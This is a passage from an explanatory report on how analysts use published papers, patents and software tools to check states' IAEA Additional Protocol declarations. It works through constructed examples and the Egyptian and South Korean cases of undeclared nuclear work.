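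The centrifuge documents came from more than 300 organisations. Russia's 84 documents were 35 articles, 30 conference papers and 19 patents. China was third with 40 documents. Five of the top ten organisations were from Russia, four were from the United States and one, Tsinghua University in Beijing, was from China. The top ten included Princeton University, which has no enrichment plant, but not Urenco, which enriches uranium with centrifuges on a commercial scale in Europe and the United States. The ranking measures how much an organisation publishes, and a company whose business depends on a secret design has little reason to publish.

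The patents are harder to interpret. A third of 485 is about 165, but Russia, the United States and China together account for only 25. Patent records often lack an address, so the software may have been unable to assign many of the others to a country. A patent with no country is almost as unhelpful as a missing one when checking a single state's declaration.

Sevini and colleagues suggest that the 68 documents on laser separation might indicate less interest in the subject, but a narrow query or a habit of secrecy would also produce a low count. The count for control rods was higher, at 1,980, partly because every power reactor needs them and companies patent improvements to them. Toshiba and Hitachi, the two most active organisations on the control rod list, appeared almost entirely through patents. The higher count does not mean that control rods are a greater proliferation concern than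 lasers.

Some of the laser results were irrelevant. Two of the papers, both with authors from the University of California, concern laser ablation molecular isotopic spectrometry, which measures the isotopes in a sample but does not separate them. The words "laser" and "isotope" apply to both measurement and separation. Sevini and colleagues warn that their results may be incomplete and are not always relevant, and that an analyst has to examine the full papers and patents before drawing conclusions. They report counts but not precision or recall.

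### Matching names

Counting organisations requires first working out which names refer to the same one. An institute may use its full title in one journal, an acronym in the next and an English translation in a third. TIM Dual-Use uses a program called Entity Matcher to merge duplicates, correct some mistakes and make names consistent across its three databases. Users can report the errors that remain, and administrators fix them by hand.

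Two examples from the control rod search show why this is difficult. The ten most active organisations include both China General Nuclear Power and its subsidiary, CGN Power Co., Ltd. Combining them would show more clearly who controls the work, but it could hide the fact that their two addresses belong in separate entries of a declaration. The search also found papers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, which share a name and a history but are now entirely separate. A program that ignores small differences in spelling could easily merge them.

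Entity Matcher locates an organisation with several branches at its headquarters or at the place that appears most often in the data. This works well for a world map, but in a declaration check it could place a laboratory in Velin at its parent company's office in another country. The analyst should therefore keep the address exactly as it appears in the paper, next to the standardised name.

People are even harder to identify, because many share a name and many names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Stewart and colleagues give the example of Ahmed, Ahmad, Achmed and Ahmet, which a phonetic search would treat as one name. This helps to find all of a person's papers but also brings in other people's. Co-authors, addresses and subjects usually show which papers belong to the same person. If two papers by "A. Imre" have the same co-author and the same laboratory, they are probably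 by the same person. Scopus's author identifiers do some of this matching automatically, though they sometimes give one person two identifiers or two people the same one.

### Mapping the links

Once the names are reliable, software can draw a network in which each person, organisation or subject is a point and each shared paper is a line between two points. A cluster of lines may reveal a project that no single document describes.

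The most active organisation in the centrifuge results was MEPhI, a nuclear university in Moscow. Sevini and colleagues found five papers it had published with Tsinghua University in 2018 and 2019. Some dealt with cascades, the connected groups of centrifuges that a plant needs because each machine enriches uranium only slightly. Others simulated how the scoop, a small tube that draws gas out of the rotor, heats the gas around it. Nearly the same people wrote all five papers. Two of the Russians had also written papers with the University of Virginia in 1999 and 2008, on separating mixtures of several isotopes. Virginia had also published with Tsinghua in 2015 and worked with the Saclay research centre in France.

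So a handful of people connected institutions in four countries over about twenty years. An analyst who looked only at organisations would see four large institutions with some joint papers, and would miss the much more ordinary explanation that a small community of theorists have known each other's work for decades. None of this suggests that anyone broke a rule, but the papers give names, dates and subjects that an analyst could look for in a declaration or an export licence.

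A link can also be wrong. One of the irrelevant laser papers had authors from the University of California and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear research laboratory. On a chart labelled "laser separation of isotopes", a line between those two would look alarming. Anyone who read the abstract would see that the paper was about measurement and remove the line.

Prolific authors can cause the opposite error. Suppose an engineer in Velin has published forty papers on wind turbines and two on centrifuge rotors. Software that averages each author's papers into one main subject will label this person a wind turbine specialist and miss the rotor work. Grouping an author's papers by subject first, and giving each group its own point on the map, keeps the rotor work visible.

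The IAEA has tried link analysis on its own sources. In case studies presented in 2014, El Gebaly and colleagues used Palantir software to see whether analysts could get sound results from large collections of papers and patents in a reasonable time. Tabirian (2015) reported in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* that one of them, Regine Schuler, explained the method at a conference a year later. Analysts extract the author, title and affiliation from each publication. The software helps them establish which countries are involved, what material those countries are using and with whom they collaborate. Analysts then discard what is irrelevant and study the clusters that remain. Schuler presented the software as an addition to traditional analysis. Neither account gives the number of known projects the method found or missed.

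### Predicting who will work on what

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have tried to use these networks to find the most influential authors on each topic. *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,517 nuclear research papers published from 2000 to 2019, using a technique called influence maximisation. In general, this technique simulates how an idea might spread from author to author through the network, then searches for the small group from which it would reach the most people.

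Chatterjee and colleagues call their case study a proof of concept, and they mention no test against known cases in their abstract. Even a perfect version of the method would have limited use for finding omissions, because analysts already know the most influential authors in a field. An undeclared project is more likely to involve someone at the edge of the network, with few papers and co-authors.

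A prediction is easier to score because it can be compared with what later happens. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on nuclear papers from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on papers from 2020 and 2021. The model predicted each scientist's future co-authors, institutions and research topics. In each test it ranked 201 candidates, one correct and 200 chosen at random. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the position of the correct answer. Always ranking the correct answer first would score 1, always ranking it second would score 0.5, and random ordering would score about 0.03.

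| What the model predicted | Nuclear research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Institutions | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Research topics | 0.22 | 0.53 |

These scores are far better than chance, but much of the nuclear result comes from scientists continuing to work with the same people. Horawalavithana and colleagues found that 99% of the nuclear collaborations were between scientists already established in the data, and that most of these repeated earlier collaborations. They compared their model with eight others, but not with the simple rule that people keep writing with last year's co-authors. The model did worse on international collaborations than on domestic ones, and worst on those from China, although new foreign partners are what an analyst would most like to predict.

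The way they selected papers strengthened this pattern. To reduce gaps in the data, they kept only authors with at least 20 papers in Web of Science, or 15 in Scopus, over seven years. That removed most students, newcomers and engineers who seldom publish. Their search terms were very broad. A paper counted as nuclear if its title or abstract contained any of 51 terms, including "civil engineer", "hydrodynamic" and "international community". The 20 terms for AI included "fair", "causal" and "transparent". Papers selected with these terms are good enough for training a model on general patterns of collaboration, but an analyst could not use them to say which organisations do fuel cycle research.

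Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024), in *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, attempted something closer to early warning. They asked whether an author's earlier papers reveal that the author is moving towards a particular nuclear technology. The idea came from software that guesses a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. They had described their test in detail in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method* (2023):

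1. They chose a 2008 paper about OPAL, a research reactor in Australia. Five of its nine authors had earlier publications in Scopus.
2. Software sorted 270 papers by those five authors into ten topics, according to the words in their titles and abstracts. Each paper's mix of topics gave it a position on a ten-dimensional grid.
3. They added the papers of the authors' collaborators, which brought the total to 29,196 records. Each author's career became a path from one cell of the grid to another.
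4. They chose four cells as possible destinations, one of them the cell of the OPAL paper. For each destination, a program studied the paths of 14 to 18 other authors who had ended up there and inferred what steps such people tend to take.
5. They then followed the last 14 steps of the five OPAL authors and asked after each step which of the four destinations looked most likely.

To answer that question, the program first used each step on its own to estimate the probability of reaching each destination. It then added up the estimates:

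probability of destination *i* = (sum of the estimates for *i* over all steps so far) ÷ (sum of the estimates for all four destinations over all steps so far)

After two steps it had picked the right destination for three of the five authors, and after eleven steps for four. For the last author, the OPAL cell and another cell were nearly tied one step before the end.

The program was right for three of the five authors, but someone guessing blindly among four destinations would do at least that well about one time in ten. The five also wrote the OPAL paper together, so they are hardly five independent tests. The program chose among four cells, one of which was known to be correct, whereas a real analyst has hundreds to consider, as well as the likely possibility that the author isn't heading for any particular cell. Four of the paper's nine authors had no earlier publications to follow. OPAL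 had started up in August 2006, about two years before the paper the program was meant to predict, so Thomas and colleagues were predicting a publication about a reactor, which is easier than predicting the reactor itself. They too present the work as a proof of concept.

None of these scores measures what a declaration check requires. To measure that, researchers would have to hide a known project from the software, give it the whole country's literature, and see whether the project's organisation appeared on the list.

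### Language models and the specialist's reading

Thomas and colleagues reduced each paper to ten numbers, but a current language model can use the whole text to identify which fuel cycle process the work might serve. In 2018, Stewart and colleagues had not yet used automatic classification effectively, partly because it needed many examples labelled by people in every language. Language models need far fewer labelled examples.

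This changes the calculation in the constructed example. A person might need two weeks to read 600 documents properly, so the widest query would be hard to justify. A model could read them in minutes at little cost, so the analyst could accept a precision of 8%. But the model could also miss relevant papers. If it wrongly rejected one in ten of the 48 relevant papers, about 43 would remain, and overall recall would fall from 96% to 86%. The only way to measure the model's recall is to test it on papers that specialists have already judged, including some that the keyword query missed. A model told to look for centrifuges may also mistake other fast rotors for them.

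A specialist then reads the papers that remain. A nuclear engineer will notice details that matter far more than keywords, such as a rotor too short and heavy to enrich anything, or a stated speed that makes sense only for a centrifuge. The specialist should also read the acknowledgements, which often name the funder, and check whether several papers describe the same equipment, because five articles from one test stand count as one project.

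For the institute in Velin, the result might look like this constructed entry:

| Field | Constructed entry in the analyst's list |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Institute of Applied Mechanics (also "IAM Velin" and "Inst. Appl. Mech.") |
| Place | 14 Harbour Road, Velin, as printed in the article |
| Work | Vibration tests on a single long, thin rotor in 2025; no nuclear material mentioned |
| Possible fuel cycle process | Enrichment by gas centrifuge |
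| Funder and partners | Ministry of Energy; no foreign partner named |
| Documents | Tender (February 2025), conference abstract (September 2025), journal article (October 2026) |
| Confidence | High that the tests took place; moderate that they concern a centrifuge, since the rotor would also suit a flywheel |

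## Comparing the list with the declaration and following up gaps

The Velin institute's rotor project now appears both on the analyst's list and in Estmark's declaration. The two agree on the address, the year, the funder and the absence of nuclear material. The documents left open whether the rotor was for a centrifuge or a flywheel, but Estmark has filed the project under enrichment, so it is for a centrifuge.

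Few comparisons go this smoothly. When an item seems to have no entry, the analyst first has to make sure that it isn't somewhere else. The IAEA's guidelines and sample declarations suggest several places to look:

- **Another stage of the fuel cycle.** A project that serves two stages can have one entry, with the other stage in a comments column. In the sample declaration for Ruritania, a waste study that also covers reprocessing has "Reprocessing" only as a comment.
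- **Another address.** Ruritania's laser enrichment study has two entries under one project number, one for a laboratory building and one for the agency's headquarters.
- **Another article.** Article 2.a.(iv) covers manufacturing, so a company that makes centrifuge rotor tubes may appear there and not under research.
- **The safeguards agreement.** States report research that uses nuclear material under that agreement, so it may have no entry under the Protocol's research articles.

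IAEA staff have built software to help with the comparison. *Additional Protocol Verification Using the Collaborative Analysis Platform* (Iancu, Wilson and colleagues) describes a system that turns more than a billion records, including publications and patents, into a structured picture of a state's fuel cycle activity. Analysts then compare that picture with the state's declarations to look for inconsistencies, and someone still has to work out why each one exists.

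### Why a project may be missing

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Did the state omit something reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research outside the definition | A grant with no application in view; no design work or patents from the same group | No |
| Work done abroad by a visiting author | A footnote naming the host laboratory; the host's equipment and money | Only if the author's own state funded, authorised or controlled the work, or others did it on the state's behalf |
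| Old work published late | Dated measurements; a thesis; an entry in an earlier declaration | Usually not |
| An organisation the national authority did not know | No entry from it in any year; open publication; a quick correction | Yes, if the state funded the work; for private work it depends on how hard the authority looked |
| A disputed reading of the rule | A written decision from before the IAEA asked; the same treatment of similar projects | It depends on whose reading is right |
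| Deliberate omission | Proof that the authority knew; answers that documents contradict | Yes |

A paper's subject doesn't reliably show whether the work was basic research. In one of Ruritania's sample entries, a university developing a reactor simulation finds that some nuclear properties of some minor actinides (heavy elements that build up in used fuel) are not known well enough. Its sponsors approve a side study, which Ruritania reports as part of the reactor project. Someone who saw only a paper from that study would probably take it for basic physics. The sponsors, a group of electricity companies and a ministry, are a better clue than the paper's title.

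Research can also be missing from a declaration because it didn't have to be declared. Ruritania's laser project adapts a method that a university developed for separating stable isotopes, which are not nuclear material. The sample declaration doesn't list the university's original work, and doesn't need to. Such work becomes reportable when a laboratory studies whether the method would work on uranium. An analyst who found only the university's papers would be right to accept the omission and to check what the group did next.

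A visiting author's address can be misleading. Suppose an engineer from Velin spends a year at a laboratory in Karvia and publishes a paper that gives both addresses. Software may count the paper as Estmark's research even if the Karvian laboratory funded and ran the experiment. But if Estmark's energy ministry sent the engineer there to develop a part for its own centrifuge project, Estmark has to declare the work, because Article 2.a.(i) covers research "carried out anywhere". The acknowledgements often show which case applies. A sabbatical on an ordinary Estmark salary falls between the two, and the IAEA advises states to consult it about such cases.

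Late publication is easier to check. When a project stops, the state reports it one last time, so the analyst can look for it in old declarations. There may be no entry if the work ended before the state's protocol came into force, because the first declaration describes research as it stood on a chosen date. A government could also claim that recent work is old. Purchase records help test that claim. For example, if an institute bought its balancing machine in 2025, it can't have used it for an experiment in 2021.

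National authorities can easily overlook a whole organisation. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) points out that a state may account properly for the fuel in its research reactor but not know about a university laboratory working on the fuel cycle. For *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, Rockwood (2018) surveyed 20 states and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The difficulties they reported included the need for training or outreach to research institutions, and much of the extra work came in the early stages. Some entries are late, and the IAEA's guide on providing information attributes many reporting delays to someone in the approval chain who doesn't know the process or the deadline.

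Not knowing about undeclared research is a better defence when the research is private than when it is the state's. For a private enrichment study, Article 2.b.(i) requires only "every reasonable effort", so an authority that searched properly and missed a small company may have met its obligation. If one obvious database query would have found the company's papers, the authority will have trouble showing that it made that effort.

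Disputes over the rule often concern safety and maintenance, because states have to report safety research but not research on improved maintenance. A sensor that detects vibration in a centrifuge could count as either. Kovacic and colleagues advise national authorities to record each decision that an activity is not declarable, partly so that they can answer questions later. A 2025 note explaining why Estmark left out the sensor would be much more convincing than one written after the IAEA asked. The analyst can also check whether Estmark has declared similar sensors for reactors.

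An openly published paper is, if anything, weak evidence against deliberate omission, since a government that wanted to hide a project would usually try to stop its scientists from publishing. But a paper might appear anyway, because governments don't control every author and ministries don't always talk to each other. To show intent, the analyst needs evidence that the people who prepared the declaration knew about the project. If the ministry that funded it also compiled the declaration, it is hard to believe they didn't know. A false answer to a direct question is stronger evidence. In Egypt and South Korea, the IAEA confirmed unreported nuclear experiments, but the governments' intentions were harder to establish.

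### What France found when it searched its own record

A national authority can run the same comparison before it sends its declaration. *Collection and evaluation of open source information relevant to the Additional Protocol* (Millot, 2019) describes how France did this. Millot worked at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, which gathered declarations from laboratories and companies through an online portal called PASTEL. To judge whether the declarations were complete, IRSN had to know whether it had reached every organisation the rules covered and whether each had declared all its activities.

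Once the search for research programmes became systematic, France declared more programmes and got better at finding organisations that had not yet registered. IRSN also used open sources to check the addresses organisations had entered in PASTEL. Company directories such as Kompass improved the declaration for the manufacture and export of dual-use goods, although the number of lines in it stayed about the same.

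France's earlier declarations had therefore probably left out programmes that anyone could have found in public sources. Some of the additions may have been borderline cases that a cautious institute included. France had little reason to conceal programmes that its scientists were writing about openly, so the simplest explanation is that nobody had asked the right laboratories. An analyst who finds a similar gap in another open country should start by assuming the same.

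Organisations also need to know what they must declare. A leaflet from IRSN (2023) lists this, including any co-operation they expect over the next ten years, whether or not they have signed a contract. Without that last phrase, a laboratory director might reasonably leave out a project that was still under discussion.

Kovacic and colleagues describe a similar method that US specialists teach to other countries. The authority lists organisations that might do relevant work, chooses sources, writes search queries, decides who will search and how often, and plans what to do with the results. Kovacic and colleagues suggest an authority might check the news weekly and scientific publications once a year. An annual search in March or April would leave time to contact a newly found laboratory before the declaration is due on 15 May.

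### Asking about the partner's half

Joint projects give the IAEA a second chance to notice an omission, because each partner's state may have to declare its own part. This applies even within the European Union, where each member state declares its own research and the Community declares such things as uranium mines, according to the text of the Euratom protocol published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. A project shared by laboratories in two member states should therefore appear in two declarations. The UK, a nuclear-weapon state, declares its joint research with non-nuclear-weapon states, so a British entry can also reveal a gap in a partner's declaration.

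Suppose Estmark declares a project to design a furnace for nuclear fuel pellets and names a company in Karvia as its partner. Karvia's declaration doesn't mention the project. Karvia had nothing to report if the company used only its own money and had no other link to the state, because private work on fuel fabrication is exempt. Then a joint article appears in which the authors thank Karvia's science ministry for a grant. State funding brings the Karvian half of the project under Article 2.a.(i), so Karvia's declaration probably has a gap.

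In their 2014 account of this cross-checking, Idinger and colleagues listed finding gaps in reporting and linking international projects as difficulties. The form probably causes part of the trouble. The guidelines ask each state for a title and a project number, but nothing requires the partners to use the same ones. "Pellet sintering oven, RU-00-11" and "High-temperature furnace, phase 2" could describe the same project. A published article that names both laboratories and both grants may be the only document that connects the two entries.

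A partner may also have made no declaration. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. If Karvia were one of them, the IAEA would learn about the Karvian work from Estmark's entry but would have no Karvian entry to compare it with.

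The IAEA can also show a journal article to the states it questions. It can't simply show Karvia what Estmark wrote, because it has to protect the confidential information that states give it. If neither state has declared a joint project, the IAEA can use the article to ask both of them about it, and their explanations ought to be compatible.

### Estimating what is on neither list

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough idea of how many organisations are missing from both. Suppose Estmark has declared 40 organisations, the analyst has found 30 in the literature, and 24 appear on both lists. The calculation is the same one that analysts can use to estimate a search's recall:

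40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50 organisations in all

The literature search found 24 of the 40 declared organisations, or 60%. It also found six undeclared ones. If it found undeclared organisations at the same rate, there are 10 of them, including four on neither list, which makes 50 organisations in total. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily make that estimate wrong by five or so, though the true total can't be below the 46 organisations already seen.

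The bigger problem is the assumption that undeclared organisations publish as much as declared ones. A government that keeps a laboratory out of its declaration has good reason to keep it out of the journals too. Here is what happens to the estimate if the search finds a smaller share of the undeclared organisations:

| Share of undeclared organisations found in the literature | Undeclared organisations in all | On neither list |
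|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 4 |
| 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 |

The analyst sees the same six organisations in every row and cannot tell from the two lists which row is right. So if Estmark might be hiding something, 50 is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

The French method makes this problem worse. If a national authority uses the literature to decide whom to contact, almost every organisation that publishes will be declared. If Estmark added five of the six missing organisations in this way, it would declare 45, and 29 of the analyst's 30 would be on both lists. The formula would then give 45 × 30 ÷ 29, or about 47 organisations in total, which would suggest that the declaration is nearly complete. The declaration may well be better than before, but the greater overlap provides no information about organisations that don't publish.

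The estimate can also be too high. If three of the six organisations found only in the literature turn out to do basic research, they don't belong in the calculation, and the estimate falls to 40 × 27 ÷ 24 = 45. That leaves five undeclared organisations, two of them on neither list. An analyst should therefore work out the causes of the mismatches before using the formula. Even then, the result is useful mainly for deciding whether to keep searching, because Estmark can't answer a question about two organisations that nobody can name.

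### Why most alarms are false

Software can flag documents that seem to show undeclared work, but such documents are rare, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents about Estmark really do show undeclared work. A filter catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980:

- True alarms: 90% of 20 = 18
- False alarms: 5% of 980 = 49

The filter classifies about 95% of the documents correctly, but nearly three-quarters of its 67 alarms are false. If only two documents showed undeclared work, the filter would raise about two true alarms and 50 false ones.

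A filter that caught all 20 real cases would add only two true alarms and leave the 49 false ones. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but a stricter filter may also miss more of the real cases.

A specialist's reading helps a lot if the specialist makes different mistakes from the software. If the specialist had the same error rates as the software but erred independently of it, they would keep about 16 of the 18 true alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones. Full independence is unlikely, because the long, thin rotor in a flywheel paper may mislead both the software and an engineer.

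Nuclear inspectors have worked with this trade-off for decades. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, lists the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm among the four numerical parameters that guided safeguards before 1991. Inspectors can estimate both for a plutonium measurement because they know how accurate their instruments are. To estimate them for a search of research papers, someone would have to test the search on cases where the right answer is already known.

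False alarms also create work for the state. For each question, an official has to find a laboratory, ask what it was doing and write a reply. If 49 of 67 questions have no basis, officials may start to answer the other 18 carelessly. It makes sense for the analyst to clear as many alarms as possible by rereading the paper and checking old declarations before anyone writes to the government.

### From a question to the Board of Governors

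Suppose one mismatch remains after all this. The Velin article mentions longer runs in a test hall in Sarne, a port 200 kilometres away, where Estmark has declared nothing. The IAEA's options then depend on the wording of Estmark's protocol. A recent example of that wording is the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Overeenkomst* (2025), an Additional Protocol for the country's Caribbean territories that follows the Model Protocol closely.

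| Step | Legal basis | Could a paper alone justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Article 2.c | Yes, if it concerns information the state has provided |
| Chance for the state to explain | Article 4.d | Yes |
| Visit to a declared research location | Articles 4.a.(ii) and 5.b | Yes on the wording, if the question remains open |
| Environmental sampling at an undeclared location | Articles 4.a.(ii) and 5.c | Yes on the wording, if it identifies the place |
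| Special inspection | Safeguards agreement | Hardly ever |
| Finding by the Board of Governors | Safeguards agreement | No |

Article 2.c obliges a state to clarify or amplify information "it has provided", so it suits a vague entry better than a missing one. The IAEA could ask Estmark to amplify its Velin entry and say whether the project used other locations. If Estmark had declared no centrifuge work, Article 4.d would be a better basis for the request, because it covers any question or inconsistency. The Protocol sets no deadline for a clarification.

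Under Article 4.d, the IAEA must give Estmark a chance to explain the inconsistency before asking for access, unless a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it can't draw a conclusion about the inconsistency until Estmark has had that chance, so the analyst can't yet treat the article as proof of an omission.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the IAEA can ask for complementary access. The Protocol sets no minimum standard of evidence, but the IAEA must state its reasons in writing, normally at least 24 hours ahead. A specific sentence in a published article would be a good reason. At the declared address in Velin, inspectors could look around, take samples, use radiation detectors, and examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards. The Protocol doesn't list interviews with the researchers among these activities. Estmark could ask for managed access,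 for example to keep the rotor's design secret, as long as the IAEA could still resolve its question.

The rules are tighter for Sarne, because Estmark hasn't declared it. Inspectors must begin with environmental samples, such as smears, soil or water, and may look around or use detectors only if the results don't resolve the question. This order is much better suited to finding hidden uranium than to finding research done without nuclear material, because a rotor that has never contained uranium leaves none behind. A clean sample would fit Estmark's account that the tests used no nuclear material, but it wouldn't show whether there had been a test stand in the hall. The IAEA could then reasonably argue that its question was still open and that inspectors should look inside. If the samples contained traces of enriched uranium, the matter would be far more serious than a missing research entry.

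If the hall stood on a declared nuclear site, the IAEA could visit it without citing a published paper, because the agency may choose places on such sites to check for undeclared material and activities.

A special inspection comes under the safeguards agreement, so the IAEA can also use it in states without an Additional Protocol. In a report to its Board on safeguards for such states, the IAEA (2014) says it first evaluates all the relevant information, then seeks clarification as necessary, and may make a special inspection if the state's information is not adequate for it to fulfil its responsibilities. Those responsibilities concern nuclear material, so an article about rotor vibration wouldn't justify a special inspection. If an article reported tests with uranium gas and Estmark refused to explain them, the use of uranium and the refusal might help justify one.

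The Board of Governors, which represents member states, makes the most serious decisions. In February 1993, after the IAEA found inconsistencies in North Korea's declarations of nuclear material, the Board called access to more information and two additional sites "essential and urgent". North Korea did not provide it. On 1 April the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material, and it reported the case to the UN Security Council. The Board had made a less serious report in 1992, when it told the Security Council "for information purposes" that a previous Romanian government had failed to declare the reprocessing of a small amount of plutonium. Both cases involved nuclear material. A missing entry for research that involved no nuclear material would be a much weaker basis for a finding.

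The most likely outcome for Sarne is a correction, which Estmark can submit at any time. Estmark might reply that a contractor used the hall for two months in 2025 and file a separate entry for the address. The IAEA then has to tell Estmark the result within 30 days of establishing it. Before accepting the correction, the analyst should check the dates in the article, because if the measurements from Sarne cover five months, Estmark still has to explain the other three.

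## What publications did and did not reveal in past nuclear cases

In September 2004 the IAEA asked Egypt about undeclared nuclear work that Egyptian scientists had described in print. Five months later the Director General told the Board of Governors that Egypt had failed to report nuclear material, experiments and facilities. This is probably the clearest public example of scientific papers leading inspectors to undeclared work. In the 2004 South Korean case, the IAEA learned of one undeclared experiment through open sources, another through environmental samples and a third through the government's own declaration.

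All of this work used uranium, thorium or plutonium, so both states should have reported it under their ordinary safeguards agreements. Egypt had no Additional Protocol, so it had no duty to declare research that didn't use nuclear material. Rotor tests like those in Velin would be harder to confirm, since they leave no uranium to find.

### Egypt's undeclared work was partly in print

According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'*, the investigation began with documents that current and former officials of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority had published. The IAEA raised them with Egypt in September 2004 and then carried out several inspections. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, sent his report to the Board on 14 February 2005. The main omissions were these:

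| What Egypt had not reported | Details |
|---|---|
| Imported compounds | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and about 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, missing from the first inventory in 1982 |
| Uranium metal | 3 kg, partly imported and partly made in Egypt |
| Fuel rods | Unused rods, some with uranium enriched to 10%; Egypt had dissolved some of them in experiments before 1982 |
| Irradiation experiments | 16 with natural uranium between 1990 and 2003, and others with thorium |
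| A pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium | Tested in 1987 with Egyptian nuclear material, never completed |
| A radioisotope facility | Egypt should have notified the IAEA in 1997, when it decided to build it |

Uranium tetrafluoride is one chemical step from the gas that enrichment plants use and is also a starting point for making uranium metal. Irradiating uranium in a reactor produces some plutonium, and dissolving the irradiated uranium is a step towards extracting that plutonium. Egypt had dissolved its samples but had not extracted any uranium or plutonium.

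The IAEA has not published a list of the documents it used. Gorwitz, in *Egyptian Nuclear Bibliography*, lists hundreds of open publications by Egyptian scientists, which give some idea of what a search could have found:

- a 1973 report on turning uranium tetrafluoride into uranium metal by "bomb reduction";
- a 1976 symposium paper on a "Small-Scale Hot Facility for Reprocessing and Alpha Research";
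- a 1978 article on refining yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, into uranium tetrafluoride;
- a 1990 document on the chemical treatment of used nuclear fuel;
- two 1992 journal articles on making uranium tetrafluoride with Freon-12, a refrigerant.

(The "bomb" in the first title is a sealed steel vessel. A keyword filter could easily get this wrong.)

The IAEA had long had access to some of these publications. The 1990 document is numbered INIS-EG-158, which suggests that Egypt itself contributed it to the IAEA's literature database. The IAEA published the proceedings of the 1976 symposium as *Design of and Equipment for Hot Laboratories* (1976), so if Gorwitz's entry is right, the agency had published the paper on a reprocessing facility 28 years before it questioned Egypt.

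Egypt joined the NPT only in 1981, so the older papers did not show a breach when they appeared. But after joining, Egypt had to list the nuclear material it already held, so an analyst who knew that Egyptian chemists had been making uranium tetrafluoride in the 1970s could have asked in 1982 where it had gone. The 1992 articles would have been a better basis for a question because Egypt's reporting duties already applied when they came out.

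Other public sources described the facilities. *Nuclear Research Center (NRC)*, a Federation of American Scientists web page last updated in June 2000, mentions a small French-supplied hot-cell complex at Inshas, near Cairo, for research on extracting plutonium. The complex's general purpose was therefore public four years before the IAEA's questions.

Papers were much less useful for finding out how much material Egypt had. An article on making uranium tetrafluoride may give the few grams used in an experiment, but it would be unlikely to mention 67 kg in storage. The titles in Gorwitz's list also would not reveal that Egypt had tested its pilot plant with undeclared material in 1987. To learn that, the IAEA needed inspections and Egypt's cooperation.

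Papers may not have been the only reason for the IAEA's interest. In 2001 it had asked Egypt about traces of nuclear material in samples from Egyptian hot cells, and in 2003 Egypt attributed them to contaminated reactor water. The traces included plutonium, according to a diplomat quoted in AFP's *Egypt failed to report nuclear materials and activities* (2005). The IAEA was still checking Egypt's explanation in February 2005.

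Press reports were less reliable than the scientific literature. The Arms Control Association's magazine reported that Egypt had experimented with uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, but after ElBaradei's report it wrote that Egypt apparently had not.

### Why Egypt had not declared it

In a statement on 25 January 2005, Egypt attributed the problem to "differing interpretations" of its obligations and insisted that its work was peaceful. It told the IAEA that it had been unsure of the rules for small quantities of nuclear material used in research. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, calls this a weak excuse in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* and points out that the irradiation experiments continued until about the time the IAEA began to investigate.

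It later emerged that in 2004 the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority had told the IAEA that it lacked the legal power to control all the nuclear material and activities in the country. ElBaradei's report did not mention this, as Goldschmidt noted in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009). This lack of legal power makes an honest omission easier to believe, at least for material held outside the Authority. But it is harder to excuse the Authority for overlooking experiments that its own staff had written about.

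ElBaradei noted in his report that scientific publications had covered the research, and Goldschmidt thinks this helped persuade the Board that the case was not a proliferation concern. Goldschmidt disagrees with that reasoning because only some of the undeclared work had been published. He also argues that if publication counted as an excuse, a state with a secret programme could publish something about its experiments and claim a minor oversight when inspectors found them.

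Publication bears on Egypt's intent, but not on whether it had to report the work.

The Board passed no resolution on Egypt. ElBaradei told reporters that the failures were regrettable but that the agency had seen no proliferation concern, according to an IAEA transcript.

The IAEA did not learn of everything in Egypt from published papers. After October 2006 Egypt searched the whole country and found more unreported material, including several items of depleted uranium. Depleted uranium often serves as radiation shielding, and a shielded container is unlikely to be the subject of an article. In 2007 and 2008 environmental samples from Inshas contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Egypt thought might have arrived on contaminated transport containers. The IAEA had not identified the particles' source when it reported that the issues from 2005 were no longer outstanding.

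### South Korea: one experiment found through open sources

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes several undeclared activities, most of them at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), and how each became known.

Between 1979 and 1981, South Korean scientists tested a chemical method of enriching uranium to see whether it could produce reactor fuel with 3% uranium-235. They passed a solution made from 700 g of natural uranium oxide through columns that hold back one isotope very slightly more than the other. They reached 0.72%, compared with 0.71% in natural uranium, and dismantled the equipment in 1982.

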